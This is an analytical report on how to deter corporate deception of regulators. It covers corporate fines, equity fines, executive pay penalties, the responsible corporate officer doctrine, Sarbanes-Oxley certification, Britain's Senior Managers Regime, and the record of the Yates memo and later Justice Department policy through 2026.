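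Deciding which companies deserve the discount is harder, because judges and prosecutors must tell a serious compliance programme from one that exists mainly on paper. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, thinks the American sentencing guidelines have encouraged the wrong behaviour. Companies rushed to adopt compliance programmes, which by some estimates could cut a fine by as much as 95 percent, but hardly any reported themselves. No company received the sentencing credit for self-reporting from 2009 to 2012, and only five of the more than 3,000 companies sentenced under the guidelines had ever received it. These figures leave out companies that reported an offence but avoided sentencing because prosecutors dropped or deferred the case. They also predate current US leniency rules, which offer more to companies that report.

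*Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that where deterrence is weak, penalty discounts for self-reporting or compliance programmes can increase the harm to society by making misconduct more profitable. Suppose the company in the example adopts a programme that leaves detection at 10 percent, and prosecutors still take 75 percent off its $100 million fine. The expected fine for each offence falls from $10 million to $2.5 million. The discount makes a lie worth $5 million to the company profitable on average, when it would otherwise have lost money.

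Coffee would ideally give no credit for a compliance programme that failed, since a good programme already benefits the company. He thinks this is politically unrealistic, so he would at least combine credit for compliance with credit for cooperation. A company that reported itself and identified the people responsible might escape prosecution altogether, as the first member of a cartel to confess already can.

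### Evidence against individuals

Penalizing the corporation can help prosecutors convict individuals, because a company that wants a lower fine has a reason to provide evidence against its own employees. The company holds the emails, test records and drafts, and it can tell employees to answer questions or lose their jobs. The government cannot do that, because employees have a right not to incriminate themselves. A thorough internal investigation may also cost $10 million to $30 million or more, which is beyond the budget of most federal prosecutors' offices.

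The company also controls what the investigation finds. Managers who oversee the investigation may protect themselves by blaming a junior employee. Coffee proposes that prosecutors and the board's audit committee jointly choose an independent law firm, which would report to that committee rather than to management. The company would get a deferred prosecution agreement only if it reported itself or at least identified a senior official who was involved. If it could name only junior staff, prosecutors should still indict it, although a judge could consider its cooperation at sentencing.

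The aim is to set the company and its senior managers against each other, so that each fears the other will talk first. But if prosecutors control the investigation, a court may treat it as the government's own, and employees could then refuse to answer questions and keep their jobs. An honest company in which no senior manager did wrong could also fare worse than one with a guilty executive to hand over, so it has a reason to exaggerate the evidence against someone senior.

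### Shareholders and workers

Coffee complained in 1981 that corporate fines fall on people who had no part in the offence, but he now thinks shareholders deserve less sympathy. Institutions such as mutual funds and pension funds hold more than 70 percent of the shares in large American companies, and the three biggest asset managers alone hold over 23 percent. Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, usually lets holders of a majority of the shares remove the directors without waiting for the annual meeting.

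But Coffee admits that the institutions seldom use this power. They compete on low fees and own thousands of companies, so they gain little from watching any one of them. Their diversification does make the fine easier to justify, because it spreads the loss thinly over many savers. He adds that the same shareholders bear civil penalties and private lawsuits, often in larger amounts, and that critics of criminal fines rarely call those unjust.

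To protect workers and lenders, he still favors the equity fine, which takes shares instead of cash. Suppose a court wants to fine a $20 billion company $4 billion. If the company has 100 million shares, the court orders it to issue 25 million more to a compensation fund for crime victims. The fund then owns 25 million of 125 million shares, or 20 percent. If the company's total value does not change, the fund's stake is worth $4 billion and existing shareholders are left with $16 billion. The company keeps its cash, so the fine itself gives it no reason to close a plant or miss a payment to its lenders.

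The fund's trustee would sell the shares and pay the victims. Coffee suggests capping the fine at twice the gain or twice the loss to victims. Scotland and Australia have formally studied the idea, but he does not expect the United States to adopt it.

### Companies thought too important to convict

Prosecutors may hesitate to seek a large company's conviction, because the company could then lose licences and government contracts, which could threaten thousands of jobs. Smaller companies have had less protection from conviction. According to a study that Arlen and Kraakman cite, more than 95 percent of the companies convicted in federal courts between 1984 and 1988 were closely held, meaning they had only a few owners.

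The danger is sometimes smaller than companies claim. Buell notes that several major banks have pleaded guilty with only short-term harm to their share prices, although lawyers used to say that no major bank could survive a criminal conviction. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty in 2014. Even an equity fine would not prevent a company from losing licences and contracts, because those losses follow from the conviction itself. Agencies would still have to decide whether to waive them.

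Large cases are also expensive to bring. Coffee would keep deferred prosecution agreements, which some critics would abolish to force prosecutors to seek convictions. He fears that without them, a small team of prosecutors would drop the biggest cases, settle them cheaply before learning how far the offence went, or indict only a junior employee.

### Fines as a cost of doing business

Fines on large companies are often tiny relative to company size. Coffee cites a calculation by the law professor Brandon Garrett that criminal fines on public companies from 2001 to 2012 averaged 0.04 percent of their market value. Facebook's shares rose 1.8 percent on the day in 2019 that the Federal Trade Commission fined the company a record $5 billion.

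A share price that rises after a penalty suggests that managers can survive even a record fine comfortably, especially if their pay depends on that price. It does not prove that the penalty was harmless, because shares often fall months earlier, when investors first hear of the investigation, and a settlement may come as a relief.

Coffee would therefore use *corporate probation* to reach senior executives' pay. American courts can already place a convicted company on probation and set conditions meant to prevent further offences, and the company cannot refuse. One condition could limit senior executives to a modest amount of stock and options during probation. Equity made up about 60 percent of chief executives' pay at large American companies in 2015, so the limit would be a substantial penalty. It would also remove an incentive to take legal risks.

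His example of such an incentive comes from the drug company Valeant, which bought medicines with no clear competitor and raised their prices, sometimes by 600 percent or more. Its chief executive received no additional shares if the total return to shareholders over three years fell below 15 percent, but more than 1.2 million shares if it reached 45 percent.

The pay limit would apply to senior managers as a group, including some who did not supervise the offenders. Coffee compares it to *frankpledge*, the medieval English system that made a group of men answer for each other's crimes. He thinks it would lead managers to watch their colleagues and report them sooner. A court might first have to find that the company's compliance was poor or that managers had foreseen some risk of an offence. Coffee answers the objection that good executives would leave by arguing that much of their value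 comes from knowing their own company, and that rivals may distrust people who come from a convicted one.

Penalties on pay could, however, recreate the problem that Arlen found in strict fines. As Buell warns, managers who lose money whenever an offence comes to light have a reason to hide it. As with fines, the penalties would need to be lighter for managers who found the offence and reported it. Coffee would not go as far as making senior managers criminally liable for negligence, because he thinks this comes too close to punishing them for other people's crimes.

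## The case for holding executives to a duty without proof that they lied

Defenders of criminal liability for negligent managers would give senior managers a duty to prevent offences and punish those who fail, even if they did not know about the lie. American food and drug law has come close to this since 1943, though Coffee thinks such liability goes too far.

Supporters mainly argue that prosecutors can rarely prove what the top executives of a large company knew, so an executive is safer if he asks few questions.

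Suppose that having his company's filings properly checked would take an executive time and trouble that he values at $40,000. Without the checks, there is a 10 percent chance that a subordinate will lie to the regulator, and a 20 percent chance that any such lie will come to light. If prosecutors must prove that he knew about the lie, he has little to fear from skipping the checks. Checking might even make him worse off, because he could find a lie and have to deal with it.

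Now suppose the law punishes him for failing to check, and prosecutors win half of the cases in which a lie comes to light. If he values avoiding the penalty at P, doing nothing costs him on average

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 × P = 0.01 × P.

He will order the checks if P is more than $4 million. A well-paid executive could easily put that value on avoiding a few months in prison and the end of his career. The example assumes that courts never punish an executive who ordered the checks.

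### Convicting officers who did not know

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, American courts can convict an officer who had the power to prevent certain public-welfare offences, even if he did not know of them. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the president of a company that repackaged drugs and sold them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or misbranded, but there was no evidence that Dotterweich knew. The jury convicted him but could not agree on whether the company was guilty.

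The Court upheld the conviction five to four. It held that the offence covered everyone with "a responsible share" in the illegal shipment, but refused to list the kinds of employee this meant, leaving prosecutors, judges and juries to decide case by case. The majority admitted that the rule could be hard on people who had done nothing consciously wrong. But it thought Congress had preferred to put the risk on those who could at least inform themselves rather than on the public, who could not protect itself.

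The Court explained the duty more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 stores. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. The next year its inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, and some were still there in March 1972. Park testified that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. But mostly the same people were responsible in both cities, and he conceded this system was not working perfectly. The jury convicted him on five counts.

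According to the U.S. Supreme Court, officers must look for violations, correct them and, above all, set up measures to prevent them. To convict an officer, prosecutors must prove that he had the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. His job title alone is not enough. An officer who argues that he was "powerless" must produce some evidence of this, but prosecutors still have to prove his guilt, including his power to act, beyond a reasonable doubt. Park's lawyer argued that the head of so large a company has to delegate. The Court replied in a footnote that even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops, Park might still have been able to fix basic sanitation in 16 warehouses.

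Dotterweich received only 60 days of probation and a $500 fine on each of three counts, and Park was fined a total of only $250. The Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016) concerned the harder question of whether such an officer can go to prison. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 about 56,000 people fell ill with salmonella after eating contaminated eggs, and officials traced the outbreak to the company. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The government accepted that it had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge sentenced each man to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

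Quality Egg had also falsified food safety records and misled state regulators about when it packed its eggs, and employees had bribed a federal inspector. The DeCosters' convictions concerned only the contaminated eggs, but the judge took the deception into account at sentencing. He found that they had created a workplace where employees felt comfortable bribing officials and may even have felt pressure to do so.

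The appeals court upheld the sentences two to one. Judge Murphy reasoned that the law punished the DeCosters for their own failure to prevent the violation, and that three months was short enough to be constitutional without proof of a guilty mind. Judge Gruender agreed with the result because he thought *Park* requires negligence and the DeCosters had been negligent. Judge Beam, dissenting, thought the Constitution forbade prison for people who did not know they were breaking the law. He added that federal rules had not required the company to test its eggs until July 2010. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Other federal courts had already upheld prison terms for officers under the same law, including three months in 1943 for another seller of bad eggs and nine months in 2011 for a medical device executive.

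The doctrine can apply to some kinds of deception. Misbranding includes false claims about a drug, and in 2007 three executives of the company that marketed the painkiller OxyContin pleaded guilty as responsible officers after the company had misrepresented the risk of addiction. None went to prison, but together they paid $34.5 million. Sending the FDA a materially false report on a medical device is also an offence when the law requires the report. But § 1001 does not include this doctrine, so it does not cover an executive at a car or aircraft maker who merely fails to stop a false filing.

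### Named officers and signed certificates

Legislators can also decide in advance who will answer for a company's statements. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. Under section 302, they certify that they have read the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud involving management.

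Section 906 requires another certificate, backed by criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if he acts wilfully. Prosecutors therefore still have to prove that the officer knew. The certificates make it harder for an executive to say that he never read the report or that the controls were someone else's job, but they do not show that he knew a figure was false.

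The first chief executive prosecuted under section 906 was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company. Prosecutors accused him of directing a huge accounting fraud. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified for the government, but in 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count. Criminal charges over false certificates have been rare since.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, does not require proof that a manager knew of the wrongdoing, but it relies on fines and bans instead of prison. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must give each senior manager a *statement of responsibilities*. Larger firms must also map how these responsibilities fit together, so that someone is responsible for every important activity. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalize the manager responsible for the activity involved, but it must prove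 that he did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in his position. Parliament had first voted to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped the idea before the regime began.

Penalties for senior managers at large banks have been rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined TSB's former chief information officer about £82,000 for failing to oversee a supplier properly before a disastrous computer migration. In a separate case, Staley had approved a letter from Barclays that misled the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the FCA's decision to ban him from senior posts in finance, and set his fine at £1.1 million. But the FCA had accused him of recklessness, so the case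 does not show how well the regime works against managers who were merely careless.

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out the British government's plan to halve the regime's burden on firms. The plan would remove the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from legislation and let regulators write their own. Firms could make some senior appointments without prior approval. The plan would also repeal the statutory *Certification Regime*, under which firms must check every year that certain staff below senior manager level are fit for their jobs. It would not repeal the duty to take reasonable steps.

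The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) simplified several requirements, including those on responsibilities maps, and most of these changes took effect on 24 April 2026. The remaining changes need legislation, and the bill had passed its second reading in the House of Lords by July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). South Korea, by contrast, has become stricter about workplace deaths, and chief executives can face prison under its Serious Accidents Punishment Act.

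### Pay that executives can lose

A company or regulator can also put an executive's pay at risk. *Deferral* delays part of a bonus for several years, so that the company can cancel it if misconduct is discovered. A *clawback* makes the executive return money he has already received. Both can apply without proof that he lied.

Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to repay a year's bonuses and profits from selling the company's shares if it has to correct its accounts because of misconduct. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that this applies even if the misconduct was someone else's. Since 2023, companies listed in the United States must also recover any bonus that executives received because of an accounting error in the previous three years, whoever was at fault. Both rules apply only when a company corrects its accounts,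 and a lie to a safety or environmental regulator may never lead to a correction.

A clawback is also a weak deterrent by itself, because it only takes back the gain. The manager in the earlier example received a $1 million bonus for a lie that had a 20 percent chance of detection, and stood to lose $2 million in future earnings. With a clawback, his expected loss rises from $0.4 million to

0.20 × ($2 million + $1 million) = $0.6 million,

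which is still less than the bonus. Deferral makes the money easier to recover, but only if the lie comes to light in time. British regulators shortened the deferral period for senior bankers' bonuses to four years in 2025. Volkswagen's cheating began in 2006 and lasted much longer than that.

Fines and clawbacks also lose their force if the company or its insurer pays them. Admati and colleagues give several examples. Boeing's directors settled a shareholder lawsuit over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, and insurers paid all of it. Insurers also paid the whole $117 million settlement with former executives and directors of Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility whose equipment had started deadly wildfires. Volkswagen paid €9 million to settle criminal charges of market manipulation against two executives. Insurance policies normally exclude deliberate fraud, but the exclusion usually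 applies only after a final court judgment, and most cases settle before then.

Regulators can forbid companies to cover what executives have to pay. British financial firms may not pay a fine that the FCA imposes on an employee, or insure the employee against it. The American rule on recovering bonuses likewise bars companies from reimbursing executives for bonuses they have to return.

### How a pay contract can undo a penalty

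Even where indemnification is illegal, a company may be able to restore a manager's incentive to break the law by changing his pay. Admati and colleagues analyse this in a model with one company and one manager. He divides his effort between honest business, *b*, and misconduct, *m*, which together cannot exceed 1. In their numerical example, profits are

4√*b* + 3√*m* − the company's fine,

and the manager's payoff is

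*α* × profits − 0.01 × (*b* + *m*) − the manager's fine.

Here *α* is his share of the profits, and the middle term is the cost of his effort. Shareholders choose *α* to earn as much as possible. They care about the law only because of the fines, and they cannot write a contract that openly rewards misconduct. The model assumes that enforcement is too weak to make misconduct unprofitable. Detection is certain in this part of the analysis, but the results also hold for uncertain detection if the fines are scaled up to match.

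If the units are billions of dollars and there are no fines, shareholders give the manager 0.4 percent of profits. He puts 36 percent of his effort into misconduct, the company earns $5 billion and he receives $20 million. The misconduct does $9 billion of harm to other people.

If the government fines the company about 13 percent of what it earns from misconduct and the manager's contract stays the same, the manager commits less misconduct, and the harm falls to less than $8 billion. But he also works less than shareholders would like, so they raise his share to 0.42 percent. The harm then rises to about $8.2 billion, undoing about a third of the improvement. The board can cause this without intending to, because the larger share also makes him work harder at the honest business.

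A fine on the manager can deter misconduct much more than a fine on the company. Suppose he must pay $40 million, twice his normal pay, if he puts more than 5 percent of his effort into misconduct. To make exceeding that limit worthwhile for him again, shareholders would have to raise his share of profits to almost 9.3 percent. This would cost them about $440 million, because he would receive the larger share of all profits, including those from honest business. The extra misconduct earns the company only about $430 million, so shareholders would do better to let the fine deter him.

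But if the company can promise to pay the fine, it spends $40 million to keep most of that $430 million, and the manager has no reason to stop. In this example, the fine on the manager works only if the state can prevent indemnification.

The model shows what a company could gain by adjusting pay, but it doesn't measure how often boards do so. Real companies have many managers, and few boards know exactly how much of their profit comes from breaking the law. Some managers would refuse to take part, though Admati and colleagues reply that a company interested only in profit could pay them more or avoid hiring them.

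Admati and colleagues think criminal liability for leaders may be the most powerful deterrent, because companies find it harder to shield people from criminal convictions than from fines. They would apply it to leaders who could have ensured that the company obeyed the law and who benefited when it did not, and they would not accept wilful ignorance as an excuse. They concede that prosecutors often fail to prove intent, and a duty to prevent offences would reduce that problem. They also suggest giving companies that offend repeatedly a director who gains when the company avoids fines but gets nothing from higher profits. Finally, they support equity fines and ending the tax advantages of corporate debt, since heavy borrowing can help companies escape liability.

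### Fault, paperwork and recruitment

Many lawyers object to punishing people who did not know that anything was wrong. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting in *Dotterweich*, wrote that guilt is personal and that courts should not impute it to someone with no evil intention unless Congress has clearly told them to. *DeCoster* revived this objection. Sellers (2016), in *Execs' Prison Terms Spark Legal, Food Industry Debate*, quotes a critic who found it "scary" that a manager could go to prison for an employee's actions.

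Supporters answer that the officer is punished for his own neglect, that he chose a well-paid job with this duty attached, and that he has a defence if he was powerless to prevent the violation. This answer is convincing if prosecutors must prove negligence, as the three dissenters in *Park* and Judge Gruender thought, but weaker if they need only show that the officer had authority and the violation happened. Congress has not settled the matter. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit criminal liability under the food and drug law to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but the final bill omitted that limit.

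Negligence is also harder to judge for lies than for dirty warehouses. An executive can send someone to look for rats, but an employee who is deceiving the regulator will usually try to deceive his boss as well. Once the lie is public, the check that would have exposed it looks obvious, so a fair court would have to ask which checks a sensible executive would have ordered beforehand, such as an independent comparison of raw test data with the figures in the filing. A mistaken judgment does less harm under the British approach, because a manager who loses such a case may lose his career but won't go to prison.

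Another worry is that executives will protect themselves with paperwork instead of supervising better. Many American executives ask their subordinates to sign certificates before they sign their own. Financial firms told HM Treasury that the annual checks on staff meant thousands of assessments, and several said that the certificate had become a formality. Most of the 58 responses came from firms and their trade associations, which have an interest in lighter rules, and the complaint about certificates concerned staff below the senior managers. Some respondents defended statements of responsibilities for keeping it clear who is accountable for what. After a deception, these statements can help show whose job it was to prevent it, and a false certificate is evidence that the subordinate who signed it lied.

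Capable people may also refuse jobs that carry this risk. Several firms told HM Treasury that the British regime deters foreign candidates, particularly Americans, although they also blamed slow approvals and the rules on deferred bonuses. Marler, a food safety lawyer, raises the same concern about *Park* in the title of his blog post, *why would you ever risk being a Food Company CEO?*, but he also calls the case "seldom used". Companies can pay people more to accept the duty. That works well if the extra money attracts people who are confident that they can supervise properly, but badly if it mostly attracts people who think they will never be caught.

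Like penalties on pay, a strict duty could give an executive who discovers a lie late a reason to hide it. *Park* leaves some room for leniency towards those who act quickly, since it describes the officer's duty as preventing violations or promptly correcting them.

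## Does an individual-first policy produce prosecutions? The Yates memo and its successors

§ 1001 imposes no duty to prevent lies, so prosecutors still need evidence of what an executive knew, and the company holds most of it. Since 2015 the US Justice Department has tried to get this evidence by making leniency for companies depend on what they disclose about their own people.

### Why the department issued the memo

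After the 2008 financial crisis, the department settled with many large companies without charging anyone who worked for them. *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2020) describes the usual pattern, in which the company paid a large fine and promised better compliance, and prosecutors charged no individuals in the years that followed, even though the settlement often left them free to do so. Critics asked who had committed the crimes the companies admitted.

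Yates (2015) responded to this criticism in her memo of 9 September 2015, *Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing*. She gave four reasons for pursuing individuals: it deters future offences, gives companies a reason to change their behaviour, puts responsibility on the right people and maintains public confidence in the justice system. She also acknowledged that many people share responsibility in a large company, that senior executives may be far removed from the daily work in which an offence occurs, and that investigators may have to reconstruct events from millions of documents, some of which they cannot easily obtain.

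Her six steps were:

1. A company earns no cooperation credit unless it gives the department all relevant facts about the individuals involved.
2. Criminal and civil lawyers focus on individuals from the start of an investigation.
3. The two groups of lawyers keep in regular contact. If prosecutors cannot prove intent, for example, civil lawyers can consider a lawsuit, which requires less proof.
4. A settlement with the company does not protect individuals, except in extraordinary circumstances or under an approved policy such as antitrust leniency.
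5. Prosecutors do not settle with the company without a clear plan for finishing the individual cases before the legal time limit. If they decide not to charge the people who committed the misconduct, they record their reasons and get a senior official's approval.
6. Civil lawyers consider more than a person's ability to pay when deciding whether to sue.

The memo's rule on cooperation credit attracted the most attention. To qualify for any credit, a company had to identify everyone involved in the misconduct, "regardless of their position, status or seniority". Suppose a company named two engineers who had falsified a filing but withheld the name of the vice president who told them to do it. It might still have earned partial credit before the memo, but under the memo it earned none. A company that chose not to find out who was involved also lost its credit. Identifying everyone only made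 a company eligible, and the amount of credit still depended on how quickly and thoroughly it had cooperated.

The department had asked for such facts before. Its 2003 guidelines told prosecutors that they should rarely decline to bring a provable case against an individual, even if the company offered to plead guilty. But Yates later complained that companies' lawyers still gave "Mistakes were made" presentations that named no one, and that the companies sometimes received credit anyway.

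Starting with individuals is also meant to help investigators build a case. A junior employee who fears prosecution may give evidence against his superiors, and investigators who have spent two years examining only the company's conduct may find it too late to establish which individuals were responsible.

### From "all individuals" to "substantially involved" and back

In November 2018 Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein narrowed the rule. To earn credit in a criminal case, a company now had to identify only the people "substantially involved in or responsible for" the misconduct. He loosened the civil rules further, allowing partial credit and letting civil lawyers again consider whether a person could pay.

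According to *The Department of Justice Is Turning Back the Clock on Corporate Accountability* (Tokar, 2019), Rosenstein argued that investigating every culpable employee was often impractical. He also admitted that in some cases prosecutors had not strictly enforced the memo, because doing so would have delayed settlements and wasted resources. If the memo had little effect, one reason may be that prosecutors did not always apply it.

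Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco reversed the change in October 2021. Companies again had to disclose the facts about everyone involved, because she thought the word "substantially" was confusing and gave companies too much say over whom to name. In 2022 she told prosecutors to try to finish investigating individuals before or at the same time as they settled with the company. Under her policy, the department also would not seek a guilty plea from a company that disclosed its own misconduct and cooperated fully, as Pink Sheet's *Corporations Can Avoid Guilty Pleas, Compliance Monitors Under New DOJ Policies* reported.

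The second Trump administration kept the emphasis on individuals and offered companies even more generous terms. In May 2025, the head of the department's Criminal Division, Galeotti (2025), wrote in *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime* that the department's "first priority is to prosecute individual criminals". He added that not all corporate misconduct deserves federal prosecution, and that civil penalties for the company or charges against individuals are often enough. He also wrote that agreements with companies should last no more than three years except in exceedingly rare cases, and that the division would review existing ones to see which it could end early.

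Galeotti also listed ten priority areas, including health care fraud, tariff evasion, sanctions violations and money laundering for drug cartels. Another is fraud that threatens consumers' health and safety, which could cover some lies to safety regulators, but the list does not mention deceiving an environmental regulator. Within these areas, he asked prosecutors to favour cases that involved senior staff, demonstrable losses or obstruction of justice.

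### The bargain since March 2026

The policy of 10 March 2026 extended the Criminal Division's approach to nearly the whole Justice Department. Companies that report themselves can still earn a declination. Aggravating circumstances, such as pervasive or especially serious misconduct, may disqualify them, according to Davis Polk (2026). A company that narrowly misses a declination may now get as little as 50 percent off its fine, down from 75 percent under the 2025 version. Companies may also get credit for some disclosures to other agencies, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq (2026). This could help a company that first confesses to the regulator it deceived.

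In return, the company must give prosecutors the relevant facts about everyone involved, inside or outside the company and regardless of rank. It must say where the facts came from instead of offering a general narrative, and make employees available for interviews. It may withhold what attorney-client privilege protects, mainly its communications with its lawyers.

But the company's reward depends on what it discloses, not on whether prosecutors then charge anyone. The bargain worked as intended in a case announced in December 2025, one of the first from the department's new trade fraud task force. MGI International reported its own customs violations and avoided prosecution, and its former chief operating officer pleaded guilty, according to Paul Weiss.

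In other cases, involving Alibaba, EagleBank and Abbott Laboratories, the department charged neither the companies nor any individuals, even though prosecutors thought that executives or managers had taken part. This comes from a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site.

### How often settlements led to charges against people

The best evidence comes from a database of federal corporate cases that Garrett helped create. *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (Garrett 2015) examined the 306 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged officers or employees in 104 of them, or 34 percent. Iwasaki later used the same agreements to estimate the risk to chief executives.

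They charged 414 people, including 26 chief executives, 13 presidents, 28 chief financial officers and 59 vice presidents. These senior people made up about 30 percent of the defendants, and most of the others were middle managers.

Prosecutors secured 266 guilty pleas and won 42 convictions at trial. They lost about 15 percent of the cases. Judges dismissed the charges against 52 people, and another 11 were acquitted. Garrett calls this loss rate far higher than usual for federal white-collar prosecutions. Appeals courts overturned the convictions of nine more defendants.

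Only 128 of the 308 people convicted (42 percent) went to jail, with sentences averaging 40 months. The 18-month average that Iwasaki used also includes people who received probation, so it understates the typical jail term. Courts also fined 144 of the defendants.

In the cases behind these results, the company had usually promised to help. Buell (2024) argues that the way crimes happen inside the largest companies makes convicting individuals, especially senior ones, "a chancy project for prosecutors". He would put more effort into prevention, above all through better-designed regulation.

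The Yates memo did not noticeably change how often prosecutors charged individuals. According to Garrett's figures, reported by Tokar, they did so in 20 percent of settlements from 2012 to 2014 and 24 percent from 2016 to 2018. Garrett's totals imply about 90 settlements in the later period, so the increase is roughly four extra cases and could easily be due to chance. If the earlier period had a similar number of settlements, the figures rule out a doubling of the rate but not a rise of ten percentage points.

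For 2001 to 2018, Garrett's rate was 27 percent, or 134 of 497 agreements. Much of the drop from 34 percent comes from 2015, when prosecutors signed 101 agreements, mostly with Swiss banks under a single programme on tax evasion. The Swiss agreements rarely led to charges against bankers, so the drop is weaker evidence that the memo backfired than it looks.

Three years may also be too short a test, since large investigations often take longer. Yates said in 2016 that she did not expect a flurry of indictments overnight, and Matt Axelrod, who helped her write the policy, told Tokar that the goal "was never heads on spikes". But more charges were still part of the plan, as Yates wrote in the memo that focusing on individuals early would maximize the chance of bringing civil or criminal charges against those who were culpable.

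### Prosecutions up to 2026

White-collar prosecutions have been falling since 2011, under presidents of both parties. Prosecutors filed 10,162 white-collar cases in the 2011 fiscal year and 4,332 in 2024, according to TRAC's *Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention* (2025), which uses Justice Department records obtained by a research centre at Syracuse University. Wiggins (2026) reports in *US Department of Justice loses a quarter of its lawyers* that such prosecutions fell in 2025 to their lowest level in at least four decades.

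Only 44 of the 4,332 cases in 2024 were against companies. This is weak evidence that an individual-first policy is fully in effect, because the category includes tax fraud, identity theft and fraud against government benefit programmes, and many of the defendants have no connection with a large company.

Corporate convictions had also fallen before the change of administration. Public Citizen's *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell* counts 80 in the 2024 fiscal year, 29 percent fewer than the year before and the lowest number in three decades. (This count is higher than TRAC's because it covers all federal crimes.) Monaco's stricter rule on naming individuals was in force throughout that year.

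The figures for 2025 depend on who is counting:

- Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counts 74 corporate pleas, settlements and declinations, compared with 104 in 2024 and 83 in 2023.
- Paul Weiss found only 34 in public records, of which 21 were guilty pleas.
- The Criminal Division's Fraud Section, which handles many of the largest cases, brought 15 corporate actions, two more than in 2024, according to JD Supra's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year in Review*.

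Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies, cautions that complicated investigations always slow down when administrations change. That explanation was weaker by the summer of 2026. McQuade's opinion column *The 'war on fraud' is targeting the wrong crimes* (2026) cites Wall Street Journal data showing 12 corporate guilty pleas so far that year, compared with about 60 a year in the recent past. The administration has also abandoned cases it inherited, and by October 2026 Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants* had counted 205 companies that benefited.

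### Policy, staff and priorities

The rule on naming individuals has hardly changed since 2021, so it can explain little of the recent decline. Changes in staffing and caseloads explain more. McQuade, a former federal prosecutor, reports that a quarter of the department's attorneys have left since January 2025. She also cites a New York Times report that prosecutors must now carry at least 25 cases at a time. A prosecutor can meet that quota with simple benefit fraud cases but would struggle to meet it with investigations that each take several years.

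The department has also moved staff to other work. In the first six months of the new administration, it dropped 23,000 criminal investigations, including white-collar ones, and brought 32,000 new immigration cases (Morales and Armstrong, 2026, *Trump's Justice Department Dropped 23,000 Criminal Investigations in Shift to Immigration*). The FBI told agents in its field offices to spend about a third of their time on immigration. The department also closed about half of its open foreign bribery investigations and disbanded its cryptocurrency enforcement team.

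Garrett compared the last 20 months of the Obama administration with the first 20 months of the first Trump administration and found that corporate penalties fell from $14.15 billion to $3.4 billion. Both periods ended before Rosenstein narrowed the Yates memo. Garrett concludes that enforcement can change much faster than written policy, because prosecutors can decline cases or settle them leniently.

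An individual-first policy is meant to spare companies that cooperate, so a fall in corporate cases would show that it had failed only if cases against individuals did not take their place. The evidence on this is mixed. The Fraud Section charged 265 people in 2025, roughly as many as the year before. But according to TRAC, prosecutors nationwide filed charges in only 24 percent of the white-collar cases that investigators referred to them in the first half of the 2025 fiscal year, compared with between 30 and 50 percent from 1986 to 2024. Individuals have also received leniency. In January 2026 the department gave a deferred prosecution agreement to a technology contractor's chief executive, whom it had charged with defrauding the Securities and Exchange Commission.

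### Companies that investigate their own staff

Most commentary on the Yates memo has dealt with the practical problems it might cause and whether it would deter misconduct (Beale 2020). Some critics worry that a company hoping for leniency becomes an arm of the prosecution when it questions its employees and passes on what they say. The law professors Elizabeth Joh and Thomas Joo called their article on the memo *The Corporation as Snitch*. Other critics predicted that companies would have to give up attorney-client privilege, because their lawyers usually conduct the interviews that reveal who did what.

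Coffee's worry that managers will blame a junior employee applies here too. Garrett warned in 2015 that executives who control the negotiations with prosecutors could stay out of trouble while lower-level employees were "thrown under the bus".

Yates answered these criticisms in a speech to New York lawyers in May 2016, which the department published as *Deputy Attorney General Sally Q. Yates Delivers Remarks*. She said that a company had to hand over the facts and prosecutors would decide who was culpable, so it did not have to produce a "vice president in charge of going to jail". A company could still earn credit if it had investigated properly but could not identify who was responsible. It did not have to waive privilege or investigate more broadly than the misconduct required. She said she knew of no company that had refused to cooperate because of the policy, and that compliance officers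 had reported that it helped them steer colleagues towards better conduct.

This evidence was early and came mostly from the department's own staff. A company that had shifted the blame onto a junior employee would be unlikely to tell them. The memo's main safeguard is its instruction that prosecutors investigate for themselves and check whether the company has played down anyone's role. That takes time and people, so the safeguard weakens as the department loses lawyers.

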